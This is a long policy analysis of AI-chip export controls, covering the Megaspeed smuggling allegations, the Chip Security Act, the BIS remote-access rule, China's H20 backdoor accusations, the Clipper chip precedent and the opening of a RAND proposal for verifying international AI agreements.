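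### The allegations against Megaspeed

In October 2025, the *New York Times* reported that Megaspeed had spent about $2 billion on Nvidia's processors and had allegedly re-exported them to China or made them available to Chinese companies (summarised in Tom's Hardware, *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*). Nvidia denied that Megaspeed had ties to China. In a letter asking the Commerce Department to investigate, Senator Tom Cotton (2025) called Megaspeed a spin-off of 7Road, a cloud company owned by the Chinese government. Cherney reported for Reuters that Singapore's police had confirmed they were investigating "suspected breaches of our domestic laws".

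These reports contain two allegations. The first is that Megaspeed sent chips to China, which would break US export rules. The second is that it put chips in Malaysia and Indonesia and let customers in China use them remotely, which was generally legal at the time. A location check could test only the first allegation.

Tom's Hardware reports that C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, linked $4.6 billion of hardware purchases to Megaspeed. That figure measures what Megaspeed bought, so it is not evidence that the hardware went to China. In a wider study of how restricted chips reach China, C4ADS also identified $13.4 million worth of Nvidia GPUs, including A100s and H100s, that had moved along regional trade routes between 2022 and 2025. That is about 0.3 percent of the Megaspeed figure.

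Megaspeed denies any wrongdoing. The US Justice Department is also investigating and has sent Nvidia subpoenas in its inquiries into chip smuggling. A person familiar with the matter told NPR that investigators do not regard Nvidia as a target, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026).

### "Counted every one"

Shortly before the hearings, Huang defended Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed. "We've studied all their deployments of our GPUs and counted every one," he said. If Nvidia had compared that count with the number of GPUs Megaspeed had bought and found that they matched, that would be strong evidence against smuggling.

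His testimony to the Senate on 3 December 2026 greatly weakened the claim. Huang said that data centres often keep new servers in boxes for weeks or months before setting them up. When Nvidia tried to check its shipments to Megaspeed, he said, Megaspeed blocked some of its attempts, and Nvidia got the impression that "they didn't want us to look at all the boxes". The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, then put Megaspeed on a list of companies Nvidia does not sell to. Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony* dates this to June 2025.

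Both statements could be true. A count of every deployed GPU leaves out the GPUs still in boxes, which are the easiest to ship elsewhere. Nvidia may also have finished counting after June 2025, although Megaspeed would have had less reason to let Nvidia's staff in once Nvidia had stopped supplying it. Publishing the number of GPUs sold, the number found and the dates of the visits would do much to settle the matter, because nobody can tell whether a count is complete without knowing how many were sold. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), Huang could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what checks it had made on the company or why it had stopped selling to it. This is a press release from the committee's Republican majority, and Huang's staff may have the number on file even if he could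 not recall it.

Nvidia could get useful evidence by inspecting a random sample of Megaspeed's servers. At eight GPUs to a server, Megaspeed's 136,000 GPUs would fill 17,000 servers. If 10 percent of the servers were missing or fake, an inspector who chose 30 at random from the delivery records would have a 96 percent chance of picking at least one of them. If 1 percent were missing, the inspector would need a sample of about 300 for a 95 percent chance. This works only if the inspector chooses the servers and the operator has to produce them, because even a very large sample would prove little if Megaspeed could decide which servers Nvidia saw.

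A complete count would also have gone out of date. In April 2026, the landlord of Megaspeed's data centre in Malaysia ended its contract and gave another company 68.4 megawatts of capacity, enough to power tens of thousands of GPUs. If Megaspeed had been using all of it, those GPUs had to move, and inspectors would have needed to find them again. Continuous monitoring handles this better than occasional visits, provided the operator reconnects the servers at the new site.

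### What Nvidia told the public

In a Bloomberg interview in November 2025, five months after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, Huang said Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips to China. When Senator Elizabeth Warren asked him about this at the hearing, he said Nvidia's investigations at the time had not led it to believe Megaspeed was diverting chips. Warren accused him of lying to the public and investors. Huang said his statements had been truthful.

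Huang's written testimony about Megaspeed also changed within two days. Hanson (2026) compared the two versions in *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony*. On 1 December Huang wrote to the House that Megaspeed "did not divert chips to China, to the best of my knowledge". For the Senate on 3 December he wrote, "I did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China." The second statement concerns only his belief at the time, so it would remain true even if investigators proved that Megaspeed had diverted chips.

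At the Senate hearing, Huang acknowledged that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China. He said Nvidia had not found proof that Megaspeed was responsible but was still investigating the company. CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony today* reports that he also conceded that Megaspeed may have been smuggling chips in 2025.

None of this establishes that Megaspeed smuggled anything, but it shows how little "no diversion" meant. An inspector could say it after checking every box and finding nothing wrong, or after being turned away by the operator. In June 2025 Nvidia considered Megaspeed's refusal serious enough to give up a customer worth billions of dollars, yet the public assurance its chief executive gave in November did not reflect that refusal. A useful certificate would have to state what the inspectors asked to see and what the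 operator refused to show them.

It was also unclear who at Nvidia was accountable for the assurance. Huang told lawmakers that Teter was responsible for export control compliance, but Teter told them he was not in charge of it. The new chief compliance officer should at least remove that confusion.

### What a chipmaker can certify

The Senate committee's chairman, Tim Scott, asked whether companies could be trusted with such sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight", according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). Nvidia is the best source for some kinds of evidence. It designed the chips and the attestation service, so it can confirm that a signature comes from a genuine Blackwell GPU with unaltered firmware. By timing the GPU's reply to a server, it could also confirm that the GPU was within a certain distance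 of that server on a certain day. Nvidia can also make cooperation a condition of future supply, as it has for partner status.

Nvidia knows much less about a chip once it has changed hands several times. Huang said the smuggled chips came from "our customers' customers' customer". If nobody enrols a chip in Fleet Intelligence, it sends the service no data, and Nvidia cannot certify where it is.

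Nvidia also has a financial reason to find nothing. Reporting diverted chips would draw attention to its own sales and give Congress an argument for stricter controls, and inspecting customers too aggressively might drive them away. Tom's Hardware noted in December 2025 that Nvidia has to comply with export rules while much of its potential market lies outside the United States and its closest allies. Nvidia does not always put sales first, since it did stop selling to Megaspeed. But Huang testified that he had learned of government investigations into Megaspeed "sometime in 2024", and the ban came only in June 2025.

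The conflict of interest is less of a problem where an outsider can repeat the check. If BIS ran the timed check itself, it would rely on Nvidia's keys being sound, but not on Nvidia's opinion of the customer. To accept a statement such as "we counted every one", BIS has to trust both Nvidia's staff and the operator who let them in. Huang told the Senate that no company could stop smuggling alone, which is a good reason for Nvidia to give BIS its sales records and inspection results, and to report which inspections customers refused.

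## The Chip Security Act and the US remote-access rule

Nvidia decides how closely to check its customers and what to tell the government about them. Two US measures would replace some of that discretion with legal duties. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress that had not become law as of early December 2026, would require companies that export advanced AI chips to verify where the chips are. The remote-access rule, which BIS put into force on 19 November 2026, requires chip suppliers and foreign data centres to find out who is using the chips.

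### What the Chip Security Act would require

The bill applies to "covered integrated circuit products", broadly the advanced chips that US export controls already restrict. The Commerce Department, BIS's parent, would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on those that are exported. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* describes this as location tracking or inventory monitoring that can prevent diversion to countries such as China. Because the requirement applies to exports, it would come too late for chips that smugglers have already moved to China.

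The definition of a mechanism includes physical checks as well as software, and companies may choose between them, as Dorsey (2026) explains in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a Heritage Foundation commentary. The Commerce Department could require a second mechanism if it thought one necessary. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes two options from the bill that do not require a signal from the chip. One is "on-site audits or inventories at the end-user's approved destination". The other is certification by a company headquartered in the United States, or by its subsidiary, that it keeps the chips under secure control.

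Certification is the weaker of these alternatives because an American cloud company with a data centre in Malaysia could certify the chips it operates. If the certificate were false, US prosecutors could at least reach the parent company more easily than they could reach a shell company in Kuala Lumpur.

The bill would require chipmakers to tell the government if they received credible information that someone had diverted a chip. According to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, they would also have to report evidence of tampering, but the location data would stay with the companies and no agency would get a live feed. Asianet Newsable reports that the bill would also require the Commerce Department to study further safeguards against theft and misuse.

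What chipmakers must report depends heavily on what counts as credible evidence. A chipmaker whose customer blocked an inspection, as Megaspeed did to Nvidia, could argue that the refusal is not evidence of anything and report nothing. The Commerce Department could prevent this by requiring chipmakers, in its detailed regulations, to report refusals even without other evidence.

The bill "may not be construed as requiring" any mechanism that could hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". This wording does not prohibit chipmakers from building kill switches, although the Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes it and claims that the bill therefore forbids them.

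These quotations come from a version of the bill from before its March 2026 committee vote. The wording may have changed since, though people familiar with the later negotiations told Eastland that the changes were minimal.

### From a committee bill to the defence bill

The House Select Committee on China led the effort behind the bill in May 2025. Its investigation had concluded that the Chinese company DeepSeek used restricted Nvidia chips to develop its AI model. Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, sponsored the bill in the House, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026.

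Supporters then tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, a defence bill that Congress has passed every year for half a century. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the House passed its version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206. On 14 July, Senate Democrats had blocked debate on the Senate's version because of the bill's funding level and President Trump's military actions involving Iran.

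By November the Senate's version of the defense bill contained the Chip Security Act and two related bills, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Match Act would press US allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment.

On 3 December, shortly before opening the Senate hearing with Huang, Tim Scott agreed to include all three in the final defence bill. Eastland reports, from unnamed sources, that House and Senate leaders had already approved this and that Scott was the last lawmaker who had to agree. The Chip Security Act was therefore very likely to become law, but Congress still had to release and pass the final text, so chipmakers did not yet have any duties under the act.

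### Who must identify their customers

The Bureau of Industry and Security's remote-access rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), already requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the data centre will give certain companies "a significant volume of computing power". These are companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia, Iran or Cuba.

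National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is how many trillion operations it can do per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. About 760 H100s, or 95 eight-GPU servers, would reach the threshold. Megaspeed imported almost 180 times that many GPUs.

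An operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting the chips between two buildings, because the rule adds together data centres that share computing resources or workloads. A customer might still avoid it by renting 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators. If the customer used all 7,000 to train one model, the rule might add the sites together, but each operator would see only its own 700 and have no reason to ask about the rest.

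Before shipping, the supplier has to "obtain and be able to provide" information about how the data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone in China or another listed country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre cannot or will not answer, the rule presumes that the supplier knows of a restricted use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Not asking does not protect suppliers either, because "knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability of such a use, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) points out.

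The supplier must keep these records, but only the data centre knows who its customers are. Even a data centre with no Chinese customers has to identify its customers, because otherwise it cannot tell its supplier that none are Chinese and that no licence is needed.

If a data centre starts renting more than the threshold amount to companies from the listed countries after the chips are delivered, it needs its own licence, and the supplier must warn it of this when selling the chips. Data centres that were already renting out this much when the rule took effect have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, or they may lose access to future chips.

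Compute used only for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products and posts that shoppers and social media users see, does not count, provided someone files a report with BIS. The supplier or data centre would presumably have to rely on the customer's account of how the compute is used, since the same GPUs can train a recommender system and a language model on the same day.

### Five countries and a monthly report

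The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal and reviews applications case by case. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, which BIS's own summary does not. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule restores older licence requirements for several other groups of countries, which is probably why the lists differ.

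Companies headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, can receive chips in the five countries without this licence if the exporter reports every month. According to National Law Review, the report must give the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any additional end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. The list does not include serial numbers. For example, BIS would learn that 800 GPUs had gone to a site in Johor, but an inspector who counted 800 there would need other records to tell whether they were the same ones.

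### Does BIS have the authority?

BIS's earlier advice left rented computing capacity outside its rules because the provider does not send the user any goods, software or technology. WilmerHale notes that BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed a new law to regulate such services. The bill would give the Commerce Department explicit authority over remote access. Representative Michael Lawler introduced it in 2025, and the House has passed it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*.

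BIS issued its rule without waiting for the Senate. It also claims that some of the rental trade was already illegal. A rule from October 2023 barred exports of advanced chips "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, and BIS now says this covered chips in other countries if a Chinese company remotely used more than half of their compute. It advises companies to report themselves if they read the 2023 rule more narrowly. Nvidia reportedly requires cloud companies to provide at least 51 percent of their computing services to customers outside China, which nearly matches BIS's threshold.

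A cloud company that followed BIS's earlier advice has good reason to object to this, and a court might agree. Congress could settle the question for the future in the defence bill, because the AI Overwatch Act also covers Chinese companies' remote access to chips abroad.

### Who checks the customer list?

Checks under the bill and checks under the rule detect different things. Suppose a data centre in Tokyo has 10,000 H100s, all of which respond to a landmark server, and its only customers from the listed countries are those in the table.

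| What happens | Would a location check reveal it? | Does the remote-access rule require a licence? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone ships 2,000 of the chips to Shanghai | Yes, unless they stop answering, which is itself a warning | Older rules already bar the shipment |
| A Shanghai company rents 2,000 in its own name | No | Yes |
| A Singapore company with hidden owners in Shanghai rents 2,000 | No | Yes, but the data centre may not know |
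| A Shanghai company rents 500 in its own name | No | No, because 500 is below the threshold |

The rule's main weakness is the hidden owners in the third row. The customer reports its own ownership to the data centre, which tells the supplier, which keeps a record for BIS. All three benefit if the answer is "nobody in China", because the customer gets the chips, the data centre gets the rent and the supplier gets the sale. No step in this chain measures anything, so even an honest data centre can pass on a customer's lie.

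The rule is harder to apply when the customer really is independent. According to Holland & Knight, it also covers a customer from outside the listed countries who trains AI models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one. A data centre would therefore have to know what its customer does with a finished model, perhaps months after the training.

Inspectors could check a customer list against company registers, bank payments and the addresses from which users log in. They could also add up the capacity in the customers' contracts and compare the total with the chips on the site. If a data centre with 10,000 GPUs could show contracts for only 6,000, it would have to explain what the other 4,000 were doing. A forged contract would defeat this comparison unless the inspectors also traced the payments.

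The written record is still useful because, if a former employee or a subpoena later reveals the real customer, prosecutors can show what the data centre told its supplier and when. This is probably a stronger deterrent to large companies that need Nvidia's next generation of chips than to a front company set up for a single contract.

BIS tried a smaller version of this approach in January 2026. A rule in the Federal Register on licensed sales to China required buyers to screen their customers and prevent unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely. The November rule extends this kind of check to data centres worldwide, so verifying the answers takes much more work.

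### Cost, feasibility and burden

Joseph Hoefer argued in Tech Policy Press in May 2025 that tracking chips in real time was not feasible at scale. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) quotes the Semiconductor Industry Association calling the mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Other trade associations want the technology "validated at a global deployment scale" before the law requires it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund calls this demand a Catch-22, because nobody can validate a system at global scale without deploying it. It also points out that Nvidia has called software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop".

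Nvidia's statement and the demonstrations on H100s show that the timing method works on a chip. The industry is right that nobody has tested how many false alarms it would cause across a million chips. But this objection applies to only one method of compliance, and the bill allows others. None of the clauses that supporters quote requires real-time tracking, and an exporter who distrusts timing signals could send someone to count the servers. Nvidia's decision to require its monitoring software at foreign neoclouds also makes it harder to argue that compliance is infeasible.

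Supporters also sometimes overstate how precisely a chip can be located. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says that a timed reply locates a chip to within about 50 miles, or 80 km. At fibre speed this requires a round trip of at most 0.8 ms, which is possible only if the chip is near a landmark and signs its reply almost instantly. Dorsey claims only "country-level precision", which is more realistic but still too much to promise near a border. These overstatements matter little for the bill's main purpose, because showing that a chip in Singapore is not in China takes far less precision.

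The signals cost little. Landmark servers would cost $12.5 million a year at the top of IAPS's later estimate, or $12.50 per chip if spread over a million exported chips. Each of Megaspeed's GPUs, with its share of the equipment, cost roughly $34,000. Staff to investigate silent chips and visit air-gapped sites would probably cost far more than the signals. Letting exporters choose audits instead of signals addresses the objection about feasibility, but it weakens the claim that compliance is cheap, because those exporters have to pay for the audits.

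Hoefer's other main complaint is that honest companies would bear the burden while smugglers carried on. The Chip Security Act would certainly burden honest exporters. But under the Act the company that exports the chip must verify its location, and a timed check relies on the chip's reply, whatever its current owner claims. The complaint fits the remote-access rule better, because an honest cloud company has to investigate all its customers, while a dishonest one can invent customers. Yet Hoefer recommended "smarter customer vetting" and closer monitoring of cloud infrastructure as alternatives to location checks, which is close to what the rule now requires.

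The Townhall article, by a former congressman, also warns that the bills could drive chip buyers to Huawei. He compares the bills to a 1998 law he voted for, which put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles and led foreign manufacturers to build satellites without American parts. He notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. The satellite case is a reasonable warning that strict rules can hurt an export industry. The Huawei figures are weaker evidence against location checks, because they describe sales in China, where the United States already restricts Nvidia's best chips.

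The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that location checks would increase exports. It argues that the government could safely allow more sales if it could tell whether chips stay where they should, and that otherwise it has to block sales to whole regions or tolerate smuggling. This is plausible, but the Fund quotes no clause requiring BIS to relax its controls in return, and in November BIS added five countries to its licensing list. BIS reviews those licences case by case, so it could already favour applicants who agree to location checks.

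## The H20 dispute and the fear of backdoors

Location checks could also reduce American companies' exports, if foreign buyers refuse chips that someone in the United States can track. In July 2025 China's internet regulator demanded that Nvidia explain whether its H20 chip had a backdoor, a hidden way into a device that bypasses its normal security. The H20 is a weakened chip made to comply with US export controls. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, but it sold very few H20s afterward.

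### What Beijing asked and what Nvidia answered

In April 2025, before China objected to the H20, the US government began requiring a licence to sell it there. Nvidia (2026) records a resulting charge of $4.5 billion for excess stock and purchase commitments. The US government began issuing licences in July. On 21 July, China's Ministry of State Security warned that foreign manufacturers might have built backdoors into some chips, and suggested using Chinese-made chips for key confidential positions. In the same week, the White House's AI Action Plan proposed exploring location checks on AI chips.

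The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) summoned Nvidia on 31 July. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates its statement. The CAC wrote that serious security problems had come to light in Nvidia's chips, that US lawmakers wanted exported chips to have tracking features, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and "remote shutdown" technologies were already mature. It required Nvidia to explain the risks from "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in H20s sold to China and to submit supporting documents.

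The CAC did not name the experts or describe a particular flaw in the H20. Evidence that American politicians want tracking, and that Nvidia could provide it, does not show that Nvidia had put it into chips already on sale.

A summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law, and Geopolitechs puts the largest likely fine for Nvidia at 500,000 yuan, or about $70,000. The more serious threat was a formal cybersecurity review. In 2023 the American memory-chip maker Micron failed one within two months, and some operators of critical infrastructure had to remove its products. The CAC had not opened a review of Nvidia when it issued the summons.

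Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would give anyone "a remote way to access or control them", as Fortune (2025) reports. Its chief security officer, David Reber, followed with a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. The post also responded to Washington, arguing against proposals to build kill switches into GPUs so that they could be disabled remotely.

Neither answer directly addressed location. A chip can sign a reply to a timing request without giving the sender access or control, so Nvidia's denial could be true even if anyone with a landmark server could locate the chip.

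### Tracking, monitoring, disabling and secret access

Both sides of the dispute discussed several different functions as if they were one. The table separates them by what each requires.

| Function | What it requires | Does a timed location check provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting a location | The chip signs a random number and sends it back | Yes, roughly |
| Reporting use | A program reads the chip's activity or the customer's job records | No, except whether the chip is on and connected |
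| Disabling a chip remotely | The chip obeys an outside command, or stops without regular permission | No |
| Secret access to data | A hidden route to the data on the chip, and a way to send it out | No |

Fleet Intelligence already reports how chips are used, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund notes that a GPU's power readings could reveal when a company is training a model. Nvidia would learn more about a customer from this monitoring than from a location check. The monitoring is less reassuring to a customer who has never enrolled.

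Disabling a chip remotely would require firmware code that stops it from working. A location check does not need such code, but the company that writes the check's firmware could include a shutdown function in the same update. Customers have to trust Nvidia not to add one in any update, whether or not the update involves location.

Attestation can show that a chip is running the firmware Nvidia signed, but buyers must still trust Nvidia, because the chip would pass even if Nvidia had hidden a backdoor in that firmware. Independent experts could examine the source code and check that it produces the signed firmware, although this would not rule out a backdoor in the circuits. The CAC's request for documents was reasonable in this respect, since a seller's denial does not prove that there is no backdoor.

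A location check would have achieved little for the H20. The United States was licensing the chip for sale in China, so it would have expected the chips to be there, and the check is too coarse to distinguish a university in Beijing from a military institute across the city. Reports of how the chips were used, or the ability to shut them down remotely, would have been far more valuable to Washington, so Chinese officials had more reason to worry about those functions. Location checks on chips sold elsewhere do not require either function.

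Reber's post distinguishes between "optional software features, controlled by the user" and hardware backdoors. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes this in support of the Chip Security Act but leaves out the word "optional". The omission matters because the Act would make exporters verify locations whether or not their customers agreed. Nvidia has also changed its position and is making Fleet Intelligence compulsory for foreign neoclouds. A compulsory program can still be open and harmless, but the customer's consent means less under it.

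### The Clipper chip

Reber compares kill switches and backdoors to the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the US government announced in April 1993. Clipper would scramble telephone calls and other messages to protect them from eavesdroppers, but leave the government a way to listen. *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011) describes how it worked.

Each Clipper chip had its own secret key, and two agencies would each hold one part of a copy. Before a call, the chips exchanged a 128-bit field containing the sending chip's serial number, an encrypted copy of the key for that call, and a 16-bit checksum that the receiving chip used to test whether the field was valid. Police who intercepted the call could read the serial number, get the two parts of that chip's key from the agencies, and use them to recover the key for the call. To stop users from leaving out the field, the chip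 refused to decrypt anything until it received a valid one.

Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, discovered in 1994 that the checksum was too short. It had only 65,536 possible values, so a user could try random fields until the chip accepted one, which took about that many attempts. The two parties could then have an encrypted conversation, but the police would find no usable key in the field. Blaze told a reporter that the flaw did not let outsiders listen in, according to an article that Koontz (1994) posted to a mailing list.

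By the end of the decade the government had given up on Clipper. Blaze thinks the plan would have failed even with a better checksum, because the growing database of keys would have attracted spies and hackers, and because Clipper required special hardware when software encryption was becoming almost free.

The main difference between a location check and Clipper is that a landmark needs only a public key, which can confirm a chip's signature but cannot produce one or decrypt the customer's data. Someone who stole the landmark's records would learn roughly where chips were. The Clipper agencies would have held keys that could unlock private conversations, so someone who stole their database could have decrypted any calls they had intercepted from Clipper chips. The location check also needs no new hardware, so Blaze's economic objection does not apply.

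The Chip Security Act is more coercive than Clipper in one respect, because exporters of advanced AI chips would have to comply, though they could choose an audit over a timing signal. NIST (1994), the US standards agency, stressed that Clipper was "strictly voluntary" for private companies. The government pressed them through export rules, which required a special licence to sell other strong encryption abroad.

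Clipper also shows how hard it is to enforce a rule with a device held by someone who wants to break the rule. Nobody could guess a modern digital signature in 65,536 attempts, but a smuggler has the chip and may be able to extract its key. A smuggler has fewer alternatives, though, than a criminal in 1994, who could use another encryption product. Anyone who wants an H100 has to take Nvidia's chip with its key, and can only try to defeat the check or disconnect the chip.

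### A record of sensitive sites

Joseph Hoefer warned in Tech Policy Press that location tracking could "broadcast sensitive locations". A complete record of chip locations would show how many advanced chips each country had and when a large new cluster came online. Foreign intelligence services would want that information, and other governments might not want the United States to have it.

Supporters reply that the locations are coarse. Even at the 50-mile precision that the Center for AI Safety Action Fund claims, each circle covers about 20,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Slovenia. This protects a secret site in a region with many data centres, but does much less for one in a remote area where only one place has enough electricity for 50,000 GPUs. Each reply also reveals its internet address to the landmark, unless the operator uses a relay, and a list of addresses with AI chips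 behind them would be useful to hackers.

The Fund also replies that companies, not the US government, would hold the data. But US authorities can demand records from US companies, as they have already done with subpoenas to Nvidia. A ministry in Riyadh or Jakarta may therefore see little difference between Nvidia holding the data and the US government holding it.

The verifier could keep much less data. A landmark could sign a certificate stating only that a chip was outside the restricted countries on a given day, give it to the customer and delete the measurement. The customer would show the certificate to an inspector. Someone would still need a list of the chips that require certificates, because otherwise nobody would notice if a smuggler failed to produce one. The list would contain serial numbers and buyers, which the chipmaker and its distributors may already have in their sales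 records. A third party in the customer's country could run the landmark, but then the United States would have to trust that party.

### New software on the servers

Hoefer also argues that features that make a chip "call home" would give attackers a new target. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund responds that GPUs already support attestation, which cloud companies use to check that machines are safe for confidential work. It says a software update could extend attestation without creating new *hardware* vulnerabilities.

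The software remains a risk, because a program that passes requests to a GPU needs some privileges on the server and has to exchange messages with a computer outside the data centre. An attacker who found a bug in the program might be able to take over the server. If every exported chip relied on the same program, a single bug could expose thousands of sites.

The operator can reduce this risk by placing a gateway between the servers and the internet and allowing only random numbers in and signatures out. These messages are short and have a fixed format, so the gateway can reject everything else. A signature takes about 100 bytes, so one reply an hour adds up to less than a megabyte per chip in a year. A malicious chip that hid data in its signatures could leak only a little, though that might be enough for a password.

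### From tracking to disabling

Some proposals already go beyond tracking. TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs* mentions a US lawmaker's plan to combine location checks with "boot restrictions", which would prevent a chip from starting. AI Frontiers suggests geofencing could help enforcement, but notes that making it secure may require more extensive changes to the chips. According to Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips*, the Chip Security Act leaves open the possibility of kill switches. Supporters cite the clause that keeps the Act from requiring them.

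The clause is a good answer to the claim that the Act itself requires a kill switch, but it does not bind a later Congress. Location checks would make a geofence easier to build, because the landmarks and the list of approved locations would already exist. If the checks kept finding chips in China that the United States could not recover, lawmakers would have an obvious argument for disabling those chips.

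Disabling chips would make mistakes much more serious. If a chip fails to respond to a location check, investigators can follow up with a phone call. A geofence that disabled every unresponsive chip would also shut down those in legitimate data centres with a broken connection. Reber's examples of what a kill switch might endanger are less convincing. He lists medical scanners, game consoles and casino machines, but the export controls target specialised data-centre chips, not every Nvidia GPU.

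### Did the fear cost Nvidia sales?

Transformer argues that backdoors and tracking are the same commercial problem for Nvidia, because either could make foreign customers distrust its chips. If so, even a technically harmless location check could drive buyers to Huawei.

The H20 sold poorly. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported on 12 August, citing unnamed sources, that Chinese authorities had sent companies notices discouraging its use, especially for government or national security work. The White House had meanwhile announced that Nvidia could sell to approved Chinese buyers if it gave the US government 15 percent of the proceeds, though Fortune (2025) reports that no regulation had yet implemented this. In the quarter to October, H20 sales came to about $50 million, less than 0.1 percent of Nvidia's revenue. Colette Kress,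 Nvidia's chief financial officer, said on its *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that large orders had not come in because of "geopolitical issues" and growing competition in China.

Fear of backdoors may have been one reason Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20, but it had others. Geopolitechs reports that Chinese scepticism about the chip grew after senior US officials called it outdated and said that selling it could limit Huawei's growth. The notices were strictest about government work, which is consistent with a real security concern, but they are also consistent with a plan to protect Chinese chipmakers.

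Demand for the more powerful H200 suggests that Chinese companies were not very afraid of backdoors. By January 2026, months after the CAC's accusation, they had ordered about 2 million H200s for the year, worth more than $54 billion, according to BGR's *China Is Cracking Down On Nvidia Graphics Cards (For Good Reasons)* (2026). Others were paying smugglers for chips with the same attestation keys. Beijing then restricted imports to special circumstances. In March, PC Gamer's *China reportedly approves imports of Nvidia's H200 GPU* (2026) relayed reports that it had relented, but The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026) found that approvals remained slow and sales small. On 17 November 2026, Kress said that Nvidia had stopped shipping its licensed Hopper chips to China, according to Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip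 remarks*.

China's reaction is also a poor guide to how other countries would react to location checks, because the checks are meant to keep chips out of China. A cloud company in Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates has more to gain from them, particularly if accepting checks makes export licences easier to get. It would still have reason to ask who keeps the records and whether a later update could shut down its chips.

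## The six-layer verification proposal and the place of taps in it

A location check can show that a chip is in an approved data centre, but not what it computes there. If the United States and China agreed to limit AI, each would want to know both. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six methods that two such rivals could use to check each other, including network taps. It is a working paper from the US research institute RAND that draws on 18 interviews with experts and has not yet been peer reviewed. Nobody has built the tap system it sketches.

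The plan covers only large-scale computing, meaning thousands of high-end chips running for several months. An operator would first declare its clusters and what it did with them, including the models, data and code. It would do this through secure hardware that lets the verifier run tests without copying the operator's secrets. The rest of the plan aims to catch false or incomplete declarations.

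### Four subgoals

Baker and colleagues divide the task into four subgoals.

| What the verifier must establish | A violation it should catch | Do taps help? |
|---|---|---|
| Declared uses are accurate | The operator declares one training run and carries out another | Yes |
| Declared uses comply with the rules | The operator openly declares a model that lacks a required approval | Not directly, because this requires tests on the model, data and code |
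| Declared clusters have no hidden uses | A declared data centre trains a secret model on the side | Yes |
| No hidden clusters exist | A government builds an underground data centre and tells nobody | No |

An operator who wants to cheat needs only one gap in the verification. Suppose the verifier has a 90 percent chance of catching a violation under each of the first three subgoals and a 20 percent chance under the fourth, which covers hidden clusters. A sensible cheat will build a hidden cluster, so the chance of detection is about 20 percent, however good the taps are. Baker and colleagues add that this reasoning does not account for an operator who might commit small violations under several subgoals at once.

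### Six layers

By a "layer" they mean a set of similar methods that together cover all four subgoals. They propose six:

- Security features inside the AI chips would make the chips record and sign what they run.
- Network taps would record data passing between chips, for comparison with the declared work.
- Analog sensors would measure things like power draw, to estimate whether the declared work accounts for all the computing.
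- Whistleblower programmes would give employees a protected way to report violations, and perhaps a reward.
- Interviews would let inspectors question staff, who might contradict one another.
- National intelligence agencies would look for violations with spies, intercepted messages and hacking, with or without the operator's cooperation.

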